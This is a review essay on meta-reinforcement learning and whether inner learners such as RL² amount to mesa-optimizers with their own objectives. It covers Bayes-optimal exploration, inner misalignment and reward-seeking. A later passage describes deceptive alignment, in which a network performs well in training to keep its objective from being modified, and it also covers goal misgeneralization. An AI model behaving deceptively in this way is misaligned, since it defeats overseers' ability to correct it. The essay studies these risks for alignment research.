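P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the imitator itself chose action a. The factor P(a | θ) represents what an informed expert's choice reveals about θ, and it must be removed because an uninformed imitator's choice reveals nothing about θ.

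Rewards don't necessarily correct the mistake. In Ortega's bandit example, an expert pulls the best of five arms 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An imitator that treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is best by 6, then divides them by 3 if the pull pays nothing. A losing pull therefore doubles the odds. This imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, while an imitator that used the correct formula favored the best arm by the end of all three. Someone who saw only the pulls might conclude that the first imitator valued the wrong arm for its own sake, when it had wrongly inferred which arm was best.

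Training can fix this problem by letting the learner act, asking the expert what they would have done at that point, and scoring the learner against that answer. Recordings can't provide these answers, however many are collected, because they continue from the expert's action rather than the learner's. The problem disappears if the expert had no hidden information, and it is small if the observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

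Algorithm distillation mostly avoids self-delusion because its source algorithm starts without knowledge of the task. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained on labels from an informed expert, but the actions in its context come from another source. Lee and colleagues formalize this requirement as *compliance*, which means that each action in the context may depend on what the actor had observed so far, but not on private knowledge of the task. Expert distillation has neither safeguard. Laskin and colleagues attribute its failure to the lack of exploration in its data, but self-delusion may be another cause.

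Editing the histories brings back some of the hazard, because an actor that benefits from 99 others' experience, or from episodes the researchers later removed, acts on information missing from its visible history. The copies still learned well. Zisman and colleagues went further in their image-based tasks, replacing the learning algorithm with a program that was given the goal and gradually reduced the random noise in its actions. Their network still performed close to optimally on unseen goals in a simple search task. This may have worked because such a program's early actions are mostly noise and so reveal little about the goal.

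### Longer memories, safety limits and changing tasks

Much of the later work tries to make distillation more efficient. Zisman and colleagues gave the transformer a built-in operation that matches the current short sequence to earlier occurrences in the context. This reduced the training data needed on Dark Key-to-Door by a factor of up to 27.

Others have replaced the transformer or extended its memory. Laskin and colleagues had found that a recurrent network could learn by distillation, though less well than a transformer. Beaussant and Mounsif used Mamba, a newer recurrent design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. It outperformed a transformer of similar size on four simulated robot tasks. On one of them, in which a cheetah-like robot must run at a speed it isn't told, only a network given the whole learning history, with only every eighth episode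 kept, learned effectively, so two to four episodes of context are evidently not always enough.

Ma and colleagues keep the transformer but add a second one that compresses older experience into a small, fixed-size memory. They tested it on bandits with an interruption halfway through, during which actions were random and gave no reward. An ordinary distilled network with a short context lost its earlier experience and had to explore again. One with a long context handled the 50-step interruption it had trained on but did much worse at 100 and 200 steps. The network with compressed memory performed about as well as UCB at both longer lengths. On Dark Key-to-Door, however, it got less reward than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which was trained with optimal labels. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their poor source algorithm.

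Some researchers now design the teacher for the behavior they want. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the agent should also keep some cost, such as contact with hazards, within a budget. Networks distilled from a standard safe-learning algorithm had adapted poorly. The new teacher is a program that searches for the hidden task, exploring more when it has more budget left, and then switches to expert behavior. It uses only information that the student will also have, as Lee's condition requires. The researchers also added a penalty on actions with high predicted cost. The penalty rises after an episode that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. Adding it lowered the average cost in four of five environments but raised it in the fifth. As with Son's planner, the researchers wrote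 an explicit criterion into the system instead of relying on imitation to produce one.

Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that old experience can mislead an agent when a task changes partway through a trial, and that good average performance on new tasks doesn't show whether the agent can discard that experience. If every recorded learner faced a fixed task, the histories contain no examples of a learner recovering from a change.

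Supervised training can produce this ability in principle. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can approximate strategies that restart their learning as conditions change. They measure dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the action that is best at that moment. Apart from errors due to imperfect imitation, it grows no faster over T steps than

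min{ √(JT), Δ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T }

up to logarithmic factors, where J is the number of stretches without change and Δ is the total size of the changes. This is close to the best rate any algorithm can guarantee. The theorem assumes that the algorithm supplying the training labels already copes with change, so here too the network gets its way of adapting from its teacher.

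## The view that the inner learner is a second optimizer with its own objective

Algorithm distillation trains a network to imitate an existing learning algorithm. The outer loop in RL² only adjusts weights to raise reward, yet it also produces a network that learns, without any algorithm to imitate. Some researchers conclude that the network may itself be an optimizer. If so, its objective could differ from the meta-training objective, and once training ends, only the network's own objective would guide its actions.

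In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the meta-RL work of Duan, Wang and their colleagues "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any existing machine learning research. They based this on Wang's argument that a network able to solve very varied tasks without retraining must be running a learning procedure of its own. That argument infers learning from the network's performance, but Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it performs an internal search. They acknowledged that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer, because researchers can see little of what happens inside networks and have no precise general definition of "optimizer".

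Hubinger explained the choice of definition in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Researchers want to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which is difficult without knowing what an optimizer looks like on the inside. Hubinger also expected training to find search procedures, because search is fairly simple and generalizes well.

The worry about objectives arises because the weights are frozen after training, so the base objective no longer affects what the network does. If the network is a mesa-optimizer, it computes its actions from its mesa-objective, which should therefore predict its behavior on unfamiliar tasks better than the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. They offer the comparison only as an illustration and an existence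 proof.

### Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization

Meta-RL fits awkwardly into this scheme. Hubinger and colleagues use *meta-optimization* for cases where the assigned task is itself optimization, such as training a system to tune gradient descent, whereas a mesa-optimizer can arise from any task, as long as optimizing helps the network do it well.

RL² looks like meta-optimization if we go by its designers' purpose, since Duan and colleagues set out to obtain a fast learning algorithm. But the outer loop scored only reward over a trial, and learning was a means of getting that reward. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this by describing RL² as meta-learning intended to make use of mesa-optimization. Algorithm distillation is closer to the border between meta-optimization and mesa-optimization, because it trains the network to predict an optimizer's actions.

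The distinction matters because Hubinger and colleagues raise two separate safety problems. The first is that training may produce an optimizer that nobody intended. Meta-RL is weak evidence of this, since its designers chose the tasks, memory and inputs to get a learner. The second is the *inner alignment problem*, making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Intending to produce a learner doesn't solve this problem, because that intention doesn't specify the learner's objective.

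### How readily an inner learner appears

Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind who worked with Wang, has said that the inner learner emerged without anyone designing it. On his account, one will appear whenever a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a system with memory on a series of related tasks. His group also proposed that the brain works this way, with dopamine signals slowly training the connections in the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then runs a second, faster learning algorithm. Critics reply that the result is unsurprising because a policy with memory will respond to what it has observed.

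Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training should favor inner optimization. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose there are N situations, each requiring a completely different policy, and the outer loop can supply P bits in total. Building a network that does x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) bits. The outer loop has to divide the rest among the N situations, while the network can apply all of its x bits to the situation it is in. The best choice is

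x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

For example, if f(x) were x², the best x would be N/2, provided P is large enough to allow it. The network should then do one bit of its own optimization with two situations and ten bits with twenty.

N counts only situations that need different policies, so meta-RL's thousands or billions of training tasks don't necessarily make it an ideal case. Wang's 20,000 slot machines, for example, each required one of only two policies, pulling left or pulling right. AdA's game worlds are a better candidate.

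Hubinger and colleagues say memory should also help, because a network that can store intermediate results can spread a long computation over many steps. They described a network that keeps its memory across episodes as "currently completely hypothetical". RL² already kept its memory across the episodes within a trial, although its outer loop treats the whole trial as one long episode.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes part of this reasoning. One argument for mesa-optimizers is that a search with a simple objective takes less code than a long list of rules, but this argument is strong only if training strongly favors short programs. Gradient descent instead chooses among networks that all use a fixed amount of computation, and a search uses computation to evaluate candidates before it returns the best one. The essay concludes that trained networks are much less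 likely to contain search than people commonly believe. This objection is weaker for RL², which can spread its work over a trial, though it must still choose each pull with the computation available at that step.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, makes a broader claim about inner learners in general. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) lists four conditions for RL² to emerge:

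1. The agent's observations correlate with reward.
2. Its observations correlate with its past actions.
3. It has a memory that lasts through time.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

The first two let the network learn whether its actions have brought it closer to valuable states. Memory lets it build up this information over a trial. The information is useful because the tasks vary; if they didn't, a fixed sequence of actions would be enough.

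Conjecture argues that these are the normal conditions of reinforcement learning. In most games and robot tasks, an agent can see the effects of its actions and can often tell from its surroundings whether it is doing well. Bandits are an exception, which is why Wang and Duan had to supply the last action and reward as inputs. An agent with no internal memory can sometimes store information in the environment instead. Even a single maze becomes a distribution of tasks if the starting position is random, or if the agent's random choices bring it to the same place by different routes.

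Conjecture admits that this last point is somewhat pedantic and that it blurs the line between RL² and ordinary adaptation during a task. An agent that turns left from one starting point and right from another is responding to its position, but it may learn nothing that would help in a new maze. The conditions also don't guarantee a good inner learner. They all held in Wang's version of the Harlow task, yet fewer than half of the training runs reached top performance even with the best settings.

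An inner learner need not plan, and Conjecture regards planning as the real concern. It cites agents that behave as if they plan and the evidence about the prefrontal cortex, but finds a theoretical argument the most convincing. According to this argument, RL² trains a network to give each action the probability that it is optimal, averaged over the tasks that could have produced the history. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to do the same. A network could approximate this average by considering a few likely versions of the task, working out the best action in each, and weighing the results, which resembles planning. Conjecture grants that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole average at once.

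RL² is scored on reward, which isn't quite the same as matching this target. Suppose a player gets one pull on a machine with three arms. The middle arm always gives a reward of 0.8. Either the left arm gives 1 and the right arm 0, or the reverse, with equal probability. Someone who knows the task would never choose the middle arm, so the target splits the probability between left and right, for an average reward of 0.5. Training on reward favors the middle arm. Maximizing reward still resembles planning, because it involves weighing possible tasks against each other, but this resemblance is a property of the problem and doesn't show how a network solves it.

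### Whether reward is the inner learner's target

If the inner learner has an objective, in-trial reward is the obvious candidate. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this behavioral definition without any internal search or explicit representation of reward.

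Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These algorithms adjust a network's weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely, without using a model of the environment to plan. In Turner's example, a person rewards a robot by pressing a button after the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations got the trash into the can. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but if training has never strengthened thoughts about the button, Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize it.

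Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that aim at reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward, as the color red did in Hubinger's mazes.

Meta-RL weakens this last argument. Turner acknowledges that with a broad range of tasks, thinking about reward might be reinforced on all of them, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only on its own task. Wang's slot machines are an extreme case. The left arm is better on about half of them, so pulling whichever arm has been producing reward is reinforced throughout training, while a fixed preference for either arm is not.

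Critics of Turner's thesis make a similar point with a thought experiment. They first consider a network with no memory and no inputs, trained with a policy-gradient algorithm on a machine whose left arm gives reward and whose right arm doesn't. The network learns to pull left. If we freeze the weights and swap the arms, it keeps pulling left indefinitely. Turner's description fits this network well, since reward selected a habit that continued after the reward stopped.

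We can use the same algorithm to train a recurrent network, with past rewards among its inputs, on machines whose arms swap from time to time. If we then freeze its weights and swap the arms again, the network pulls the losing arm a few times, perhaps five, before switching. The critics interpret this as an inner algorithm that estimates the probability of a swap and chooses the arm with the higher expected reward. On this reading, an outer algorithm that never plans has produced an inner one that aims at reward.

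The thought experiment shows that we can't infer what a trained network does from how its outer algorithm works. An algorithm that only strengthens rewarded actions can produce a network whose choices follow reward even when its weights are frozen, and Wang's experiments provide real examples. But the thought experiment doesn't show that the network estimates anything. The critics mention a simple rule it could use instead, which is to stay with the last arm if past rewards add up to more than some threshold and otherwise change arms.

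An optimizer and a fixed rule can be hard to tell apart by their behavior. Suppose the good arm pays 75% of the time, the bad arm pays 25% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the arms swap before each pull. A player who starts out sure of having the good arm and then loses repeatedly should switch after the fourth loss, when the probability of being on the bad arm is about 55%. A fixed rule of switching after four straight losses would produce the same behavior.

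The two differ after three losses, a win and two more losses. The probability of being on the bad arm is then about 57%, so the calculating player switches while the simple rule does not. A slightly better rule gets both cases right. It keeps a counter, adds one for a loss, subtracts one for a win without going below zero, and switches at four. This works because each loss triples the odds of being on the bad arm and each win divides them by three. The counter roughly tracks those odds, so we could describe the rule either as a simple habit or as a rough form of Bayesian inference.

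The thought experiment also doesn't apply Turner's own test, because completing the task and getting the reward are the same thing on a slot machine, so the network never has to choose between them. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, addresses the more general case in a reply to the essay. He expects that in a system that understands the world well, choosing actions expected to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should select the reward-seeking policy over time. Turner doubts that training reliably reaches such a global optimum. Which policy training selects may depend on how often the two score differently, since training has no basis for preferring either if reward always coincides with completing the task.

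Turner's thesis is compatible with the view that the inner learner is an optimizer. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote Hubinger's paper, replied to Turner that the paper already assumed that reward works by reinforcing computations and doesn't encode the trained system's goal. Van Merwijk thinks the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call reward an "objective". Both positions allow for a mesa-optimizer whose objective is something other than reward.

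### When the network has to supply its own reward

In RL² and algorithm distillation, the network can read the reward from its input, so it has little need to represent it internally. In *What is inner alignment?*, alignment researcher Jan Leike describes *rewardless meta-RL*, in which the network sees observations but not rewards during a trial. The training program computes the reward separately and uses the total to adjust the weights after the trial. To do well, the network must learn which observations go with reward and change its behavior accordingly. Leike concludes that the network needs a representation of the reward function, probably one that researchers can't easily inspect.

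Leike's example is a bandit that returns a list of numbers, o, instead of a payout. The hidden reward is r = f(o), where f is the same on every machine. During training, the network learns an approximation of f, called g. On a new machine, it tries the arms, compares the values of g, and settles on the arm with the highest value. If the test machines produce kinds of observations absent from training, g may approximate f badly on them, even though f hasn't changed.

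To see how this could happen, suppose each observation has two parts, o₁ and o₂, and the true reward is o₁. On every training machine the two parts are equal. The network could then learn any mixture

g(o) = w · o₁ + (1 − w) · o₂

and make perfect choices in training, whatever the value of w. Now give it a machine on which one arm always returns (0.9, 0.2) and the other always returns (0.3, 0.8). If w is below one half, the network prefers the second arm. It explores properly, identifies the arm with the higher g, and sticks with it, earning 0.3 per pull when it could have had 0.9. Its ability to learn is intact, but it is learning to get the wrong thing.

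Leike defines *inner misalignment* as a mismatch between the reward function that the network implicitly represents and the desired one. This is the clearest case for saying that an inner learner has its own objective, because something in the network has to replace the reward input used in RL². That replacement may not have to do much, since when each arm always returns the same observation, any g that ranks the arms in the same order as f will lead to the same final choice. Leike's definition also doesn't require search, so a network can be misaligned in Leike's sense without being a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger's.

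Language models may be in a similar position more often than slot-machine players. Leike imagines training a model on many board games, each described in words, and letting it play a few rounds of each. The model has to work out from the rules what counts as winning. If people later invent a game and describe it in an unfamiliar way, perhaps in another language, the model may misread the goal and plan skillfully for the wrong one. The model could also cause such a change itself. If its toxic language drove away some users, those who remained might prefer different games, with winning conditions that it misunderstands. As evidence, Leike cites a maze experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues in which an agent trained to reach yellow gems preferred a yellow star to a red gem.

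Leike proposes detecting the change and retraining the network on the new tasks, using a reward function that people trust there. In the two-part example, this would work quickly, since training on machines where o₁ and o₂ differ would push w toward 1. But the designers must notice the change and judge the new outcomes correctly. When the reward function is a model trained on human feedback, they also have to update it fast enough to keep up. Where mistakes are serious, the network needs to explore safely until retraining is done.

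### Which of these claims need search

Several of these arguments work whether or not the network searches. *Selection vs Control*, which the alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote soon after Hubinger's paper appeared, offers a way to sort them by separating two things that people call optimization. A *selection* process can try many candidates, get feedback on each, and output the best, and only the final output matters. Training a network by gradient descent is an example. A *control* process gets one path through the world, and every step matters. A thermostat and a heat-seeking missile are controllers, and neither has to compare alternatives internally.

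Hubinger's definition of an optimizer covers only selection. Demski classes the multi-armed bandit as a control problem, because the player receives the outcome of every pull, including the exploratory ones. Wang's network is therefore a controller, and a fairly good one. It explores by actually pulling both arms, which can lose it reward. To meet Hubinger's definition, it would have to search internally, comparing options before it pulls. Chess programs do both selection and control, since they choose each move by searching through possible continuations and have to play each game well from start to finish.

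Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A *mesa-searcher* pursues an objective by running an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner. A *mesa-controller* steers effectively toward an objective by any means, such as search, thermostat-like feedback or memorized responses. Demski uses *mesa-learning* when a learning algorithm emerges inside a trained system, with or without search. Of the three terms, mesa-learning best fits what can be established about RL² from its behavior alone.

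Demski also doubts that search has a sharp boundary. Heuristic searches, methods that approach a solution step by step, formulas that give the solution directly, and decision trees all fall between checking every option and looking up a stored answer. The loss counter for the slot machine is somewhere toward the lookup end, and a full calculation of the odds is not far from it. Other researchers have used "mesa-optimization" more loosely than Hubinger did. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues apply the term to a learned process that runs within a transformer's forward pass. A process described as mesa-optimization in one paper may therefore not meet another paper's definition.

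A frozen network need not perform search to learn within a trial, or to competently pursue the wrong thing on a new task. Demski argues that a searcher and a controller that are equally effective are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. But Richard Ngo, another researcher, pointed out to Demski that a category broad enough to cover both seems to include any highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding completely short-sighted policies, but did not settle on a definition of "completely short-sighted".

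Attributing a mesa-objective to a network requires that the network perform search, because Hubinger and colleagues define the term as the criterion a search uses. Their argument that training will favor optimizers also depends on search, which they say is compact and adapts to new situations, although Demski thinks some of the reasoning applies to other effective strategies. Hubinger and colleagues themselves only assume a link between search and a coherent objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

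Another claim is that a network will pursue the same wrong objective across many new situations. Demski suggests that the important property here may be an explicit representation of the goal, separate from the network's knowledge of the world. If a network has only learned a set of responses, one of them may be wrong for a new task, but there is little reason for the others to err toward the same objective. A network with a separate goal would apply it in every situation, whether it found its actions by search or by formula.

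The most alarming possibility that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is *deceptive alignment*, in which a mesa-optimizer performs well in training to keep the outer loop from changing its objective. This requires much more than an inner learner. The network must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, have some model of the training criterion, and expect the threat of modification to end. Wang's slot-machine training wouldn't encourage an objective that extends that far, because the network's memory is reset for each machine and its score on one machine doesn't depend on how it played the last.

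## The view that there is one objective and a policy that responds to evidence

Rohin Shah, who later led the research in *Goal Misgeneralization*, argued in 2020 that a network can explore a slot machine and settle on the better arm without having an objective of its own. He was replying to an online post that treated Botvinick's account of an emergent inner learner as evidence for mesa-optimization.

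Shah reasoned that because the odds are hidden, the best policy has to track past payouts and choose accordingly. On a problem this simple, with plenty of data, reinforcement learning usually finds a policy close to the best one. Basic theory therefore predicts that a network with memory will explore first and exploit later, and Shah thought that seeing a network do so should not change the mind of anyone who knew the theory.

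Shah acknowledged that training can get stuck, that the network may be unable to represent the best policy, and that very rare rewards can leave behavior close to random. But Shah still starts by guessing that an algorithm will find the optimal policy, then looks for reasons why a particular case might differ. Someone who had expected training to fail on slot machines would have been right to revise that view.

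We can put the point about evidence in terms of probabilities. Let S be the hypothesis that the network searches internally, and let E be the observation that it explores and then exploits. Observing E multiplies the odds of S by

P(E | S) / P(E | not S)

A network that searches would behave this way, but so would one with well-tuned responses. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the observation is almost no evidence of search. Broadening "search" to cover anything that learns quickly doesn't help, because every generally intelligent policy would then search by definition, and an experiment on slot machines can't make that more likely.

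Hubinger agreed that the result was neither new nor informative about the network's internal structure. RL² could still be the best available candidate for mesa-optimization, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested, even if its behavior doesn't settle whether it is an example. The post's author asked why experienced machine learning researchers had found the result surprising if it was so predictable. Shah had no explanation and accepted their surprise as evidence that the result was less obvious to specialists than Shah had assumed, but that surprise doesn't change the ratio.

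### One problem with the task hidden

Duan and colleagues describe RL² much as Shah does, treating a whole trial as a single partially observable problem in which the task is hidden. Feldbaum called such problems "dual control", meaning that the controller simultaneously steers the state of a system and its own estimate of that state.

Their maze experiment is an example. The network saw a small maze in first person and had to find a target, with a small penalty for every step. It got two episodes in each maze, with the walls and target in the same place both times. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second. In new mazes, the best trained network took an average of 52 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second, counting only successful attempts. In about 92% of the mazes, the second attempt took no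 longer than the first.

After the reduction, there is one quantity to maximize, reward over both episodes, even though it is natural to describe such a network as seeking information and then seeking the target. Knowing the maze is useful because it shortens the second episode. The network sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again, which on this view is a failure to reach the optimum rather than a sign of another aim.

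According to *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019), an ideal network that can see the full state within each task can choose its best action from the current state and its *belief*, the posterior probability of each task given what it has observed so far. It doesn't need to remember the full history. On a two-armed slot machine with independent arms, the belief depends only on four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. Over a trial of 20 pulls, the network might have to choose after any of about 367 billion possible histories, but there are only 8,855 possible sets of counts.

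Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied decision problems whose states include the agent's uncertainty about the task. Duff called these states *hyperstates* and noted that their number grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Researchers call this kind of problem a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. This is still a standard formulation of meta-RL, used for example in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The exact belief about the task is usually impractical to calculate, so what a network learns on harder tasks is likely to be an approximation.

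### Why training on average reward leads to Bayesian inference

Duff described the search for the best learning strategy as a kind of meta-problem, in which "best" is relative to a distribution of environments the learner is likely to meet. Meta-training also uses such a distribution. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) credits Pedro Ortega and colleagues with showing in 2019 that meta-training produces Bayesian inference even though nobody programs the inference or tells the network which task it is in.

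To see why, suppose that half of the training machines pay 80% of the time on the left arm and 20% on the right, and the other half do the reverse. If a network pulls left first, it gets nothing on 20% of the machines with a good left arm and 80% of those with a good right arm. So four in five trials with this history are on machines where the right arm is better. The network has the same information in all of these trials, so it must respond the same way. If it now pulls right, it earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, compared with 0.32 for pulling left. The outer loop only strengthens whatever earned more reward, but the trials it learns from already come in the proportions that Bayes' rule would give.

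The same reasoning works in general. Leaving out discounting, the meta-training objective is

J = Σ_τ P(τ) Σ_h P(h | τ) Σ_a π(a | h) · r_τ(h, a)

where τ is a task, h is a history after which the network has to act, π(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a, and r_τ(h, a) is the average reward for that action in that task. Since P(τ) · P(h | τ) equals P(h) · P(τ | h), we can rewrite this as

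J = Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π(a | h) Σ_τ P(τ | h) · r_τ(h, a)

For each history, J now contains an average over the tasks that could have produced it, weighted by their posterior probabilities. An action also affects which histories come next, so the best policy has to count later rewards as well:

π*(h) = argmax_a Σ_τ P(τ | h) · Q_τ(h, a)

Here Q_τ(h, a) is the expected total reward over the rest of the trial if the task is τ and the network takes action a now, then follows π*. The policy π* is Bayes-optimal for the task prior.

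The network's own action probabilities depend only on the history, so they are the same in every task and cancel out of P(τ | h). A network that maximizes J therefore does not treat its earlier choices as evidence about the task, which protects it from the self-delusion that can affect imitators of an informed expert.

### A two-arm example

Suppose arm A has a known expected reward of 0.55. Arm B gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With one pull left, A is the better choice because B's expected reward is 0.50.

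With two pulls left, the first payout can guide the second choice. If B pays, its expected payout rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the player should pull it again. If it doesn't pay, its expected payout falls to 1/3 and the player should switch to A. Starting with B is therefore worth

0.5 + 0.5 × (2/3) + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108

These are the expected totals for the possible plans:

| Plan | Expected total |
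|---|---|
| A, then A | 1.10 |
| A, then B, or B, then A | 1.05 |
| B, then B | 1.00 |
| B, then B again after a win or A after a loss | 1.108 |

Trying B first lowers the expected payout of the first pull by 0.05. Half of the time, it leads to a second pull worth 0.667 instead of 0.55, which raises the expected payout of the second pull by about 0.058. The player gets this gain only by responding to the first payout, since no plan that fixes both pulls in advance is worth more than 1.10.

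Exploration thus follows from maximizing total reward, with no bonus for curiosity. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (Wang, Lizotte and colleagues, 2005) explains that reducing uncertainty is "not valued for its own sake" in such a calculation, only for the future reward it may bring. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise says that optimal exploration ignores uncertainty that does not affect later returns. For example, a player who has arm A gains nothing by finding out whether B pays 10% or 20% of the time.

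Small changes to the problem can change whether exploration is worthwhile. If A gave a reward of 0.56, trying B would no longer be worthwhile with two pulls left, but it would be with three. In the original example, if the second pull counted for less than about 86% of the first, the player should pull A twice. A network that never tries B may therefore be maximizing reward over a short trial or with heavy discounting.

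Reward has two functions in this example. A payout of 1 from B adds to the total and is also evidence that B is a good arm. Suppose A also pays in ones and zeros. A payout of 1 from A adds just as much to the total, but it shouldn't affect the next choice because A's average is already known. So a network that hardly reacts to a reward may still be maximizing reward and have nothing to learn from that payout.

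Even with perfect play, a player who doesn't know B's odds earns less than one who was told them before starting. The informed player would earn about 1.30 over the two pulls. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that a Bayes-optimal policy usually earns less than the best policy for a known task, because it may need extra actions to gather information. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver first accelerates and brakes a few times, which slows the first lap.

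The example also shows how Bayes-optimal play differs from Thompson sampling, which the Decision-Pretrained Transformer approximates. Thompson sampling draws a possible payout rate for B and pulls B if the draw is above 0.55, which happens 45% of the time. It does this even on the last pull, when new information can no longer help, so it earns about 0.53 on average instead of 0.55. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues found that Thompson sampling tended to explore too much in their experiments. The policy π* avoids this because it chooses actions by their average payoff across tasks instead of by a single draw.

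A network could play the two-pull game perfectly by storing three responses: pull B first, pull B again after a win, and pull A after a loss. Another network could make the same choices by calculating and comparing 1.108 and 1.10, which would be a small internal search with expected reward as its criterion.

Conventional programs can either work out an approximate policy in advance or, each time they act, look ahead from the current belief through a tree of possible actions and outcomes. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues chose to look ahead because the program can then concentrate on the beliefs it actually reaches, though each decision takes more computation. RL² does its training in advance, but its network could still look ahead during a trial. The Bayesian derivation specifies which action is best, but not how the network finds it. In long trials with complicated tasks, no network could store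 a response to every possible history, so it would have to compute something more compact. That could be a search, but a few running counts might also be enough.

### How closely trained networks match the Bayes-optimal solution

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 kinds of task for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten of these, a recurrent network saw a series of random draws, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias, and had to predict the next one. The other four were two-armed slot machines. Each trial lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks on each kind of task.

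For prediction, the researchers gave the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same observations and measured how far apart their probabilities were. On slot machines, several policies can be equally good, so they compared the rewards earned instead. By these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal solutions. The networks differed from one another early in training but later converged on Bayes-optimal behavior in very similar ways. They learned good play in some parts of the trial sooner than in others.

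The researchers also asked whether the network and the Bayes-optimal solution performed similar computations. They treated each as a state machine, with a memory state, a rule for updating it after each input, and a rule for producing an output. For a coin, the Bayes-optimal machine's state is the number of heads and tails so far. One machine *simulates* another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first, so that their states still match after any sequence of inputs and their outputs are the same. If each can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

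Real networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues tested for approximate simulation. They first reduced the network's memory to the same number of dimensions as the Bayes-optimal state, which preserved most of the variation. They then trained a small network to translate the states of one machine into those of the other, and measured the errors in states and outputs.

The Bayes-optimal machine simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks did not always simulate it accurately, probably because they retained more information than they needed. Training does not particularly push a network to discard the order of the coin flips, for example. The Bayes-optimal machine is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because both sequences contain two heads and one tail. A network may be in a different state after each, and then no single translation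 from the Bayes-optimal state can be right for both.

This is better evidence about how the network works internally than good scores alone. It suggests that a trained network's memory contains the information a Bayesian would need, and that the network uses it almost correctly. But similar states are weak evidence unless the outputs are also similar, because even untrained networks often had low state errors on the slot machines. The researchers suspect that a large random network puts almost every history in a different state, so a translator can recover the counts from its memory even though the network hasn't learned to use them.

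The simulation test also doesn't show whether the networks plan, because it compares the states and outputs at each step but not the computation that connects them. On slot machines, the Bayes-optimal agent chose each arm by comparing scores, called Gittins indices, that the researchers had calculated in advance. A network that matches this agent might do something similar, or it might look ahead internally and reach the same choices.

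Mikulik and colleagues say their conclusion requires that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training converges on it. They warn that either condition may fail on more complex tasks. The second may have failed in Duan's trials with 50 arms and 500 pulls.

Their claims also concern tasks from the training distribution. In further tests, networks trained on 20-step trials did surprisingly well over as many as 1,000 steps, which suggests they had learned a general rule for updating on evidence. But the theory didn't predict this, and the researchers couldn't explain how it worked.

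### Recognizing a task and learning one

People who say that RL² produces a second learning algorithm can accept all of this. Shah thinks it is reasonable to describe the slot-machine network both as conditioning on observations and as a separate learning algorithm. He agrees that the learning happens in its activations, but objected to treating the word "learning" as new evidence of internal search. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* uses both descriptions. It describes a model with fixed weights as implementing an adaptive algorithm in its activations, with a summary of the evidence about the current task at the core of that algorithm.

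Kinds of adaptation may still differ in an important way. Another participant in the 2020 discussion distinguished *task location* from *task learning*. In task location, a system can already handle a wide range of environments and only has to find out which one it is in. In task learning, it gains new capabilities as it encounters new parts of the world. This participant classed slot machines firmly as task location, and Shah replied that the slot-machine results were also almost no evidence of task learning.

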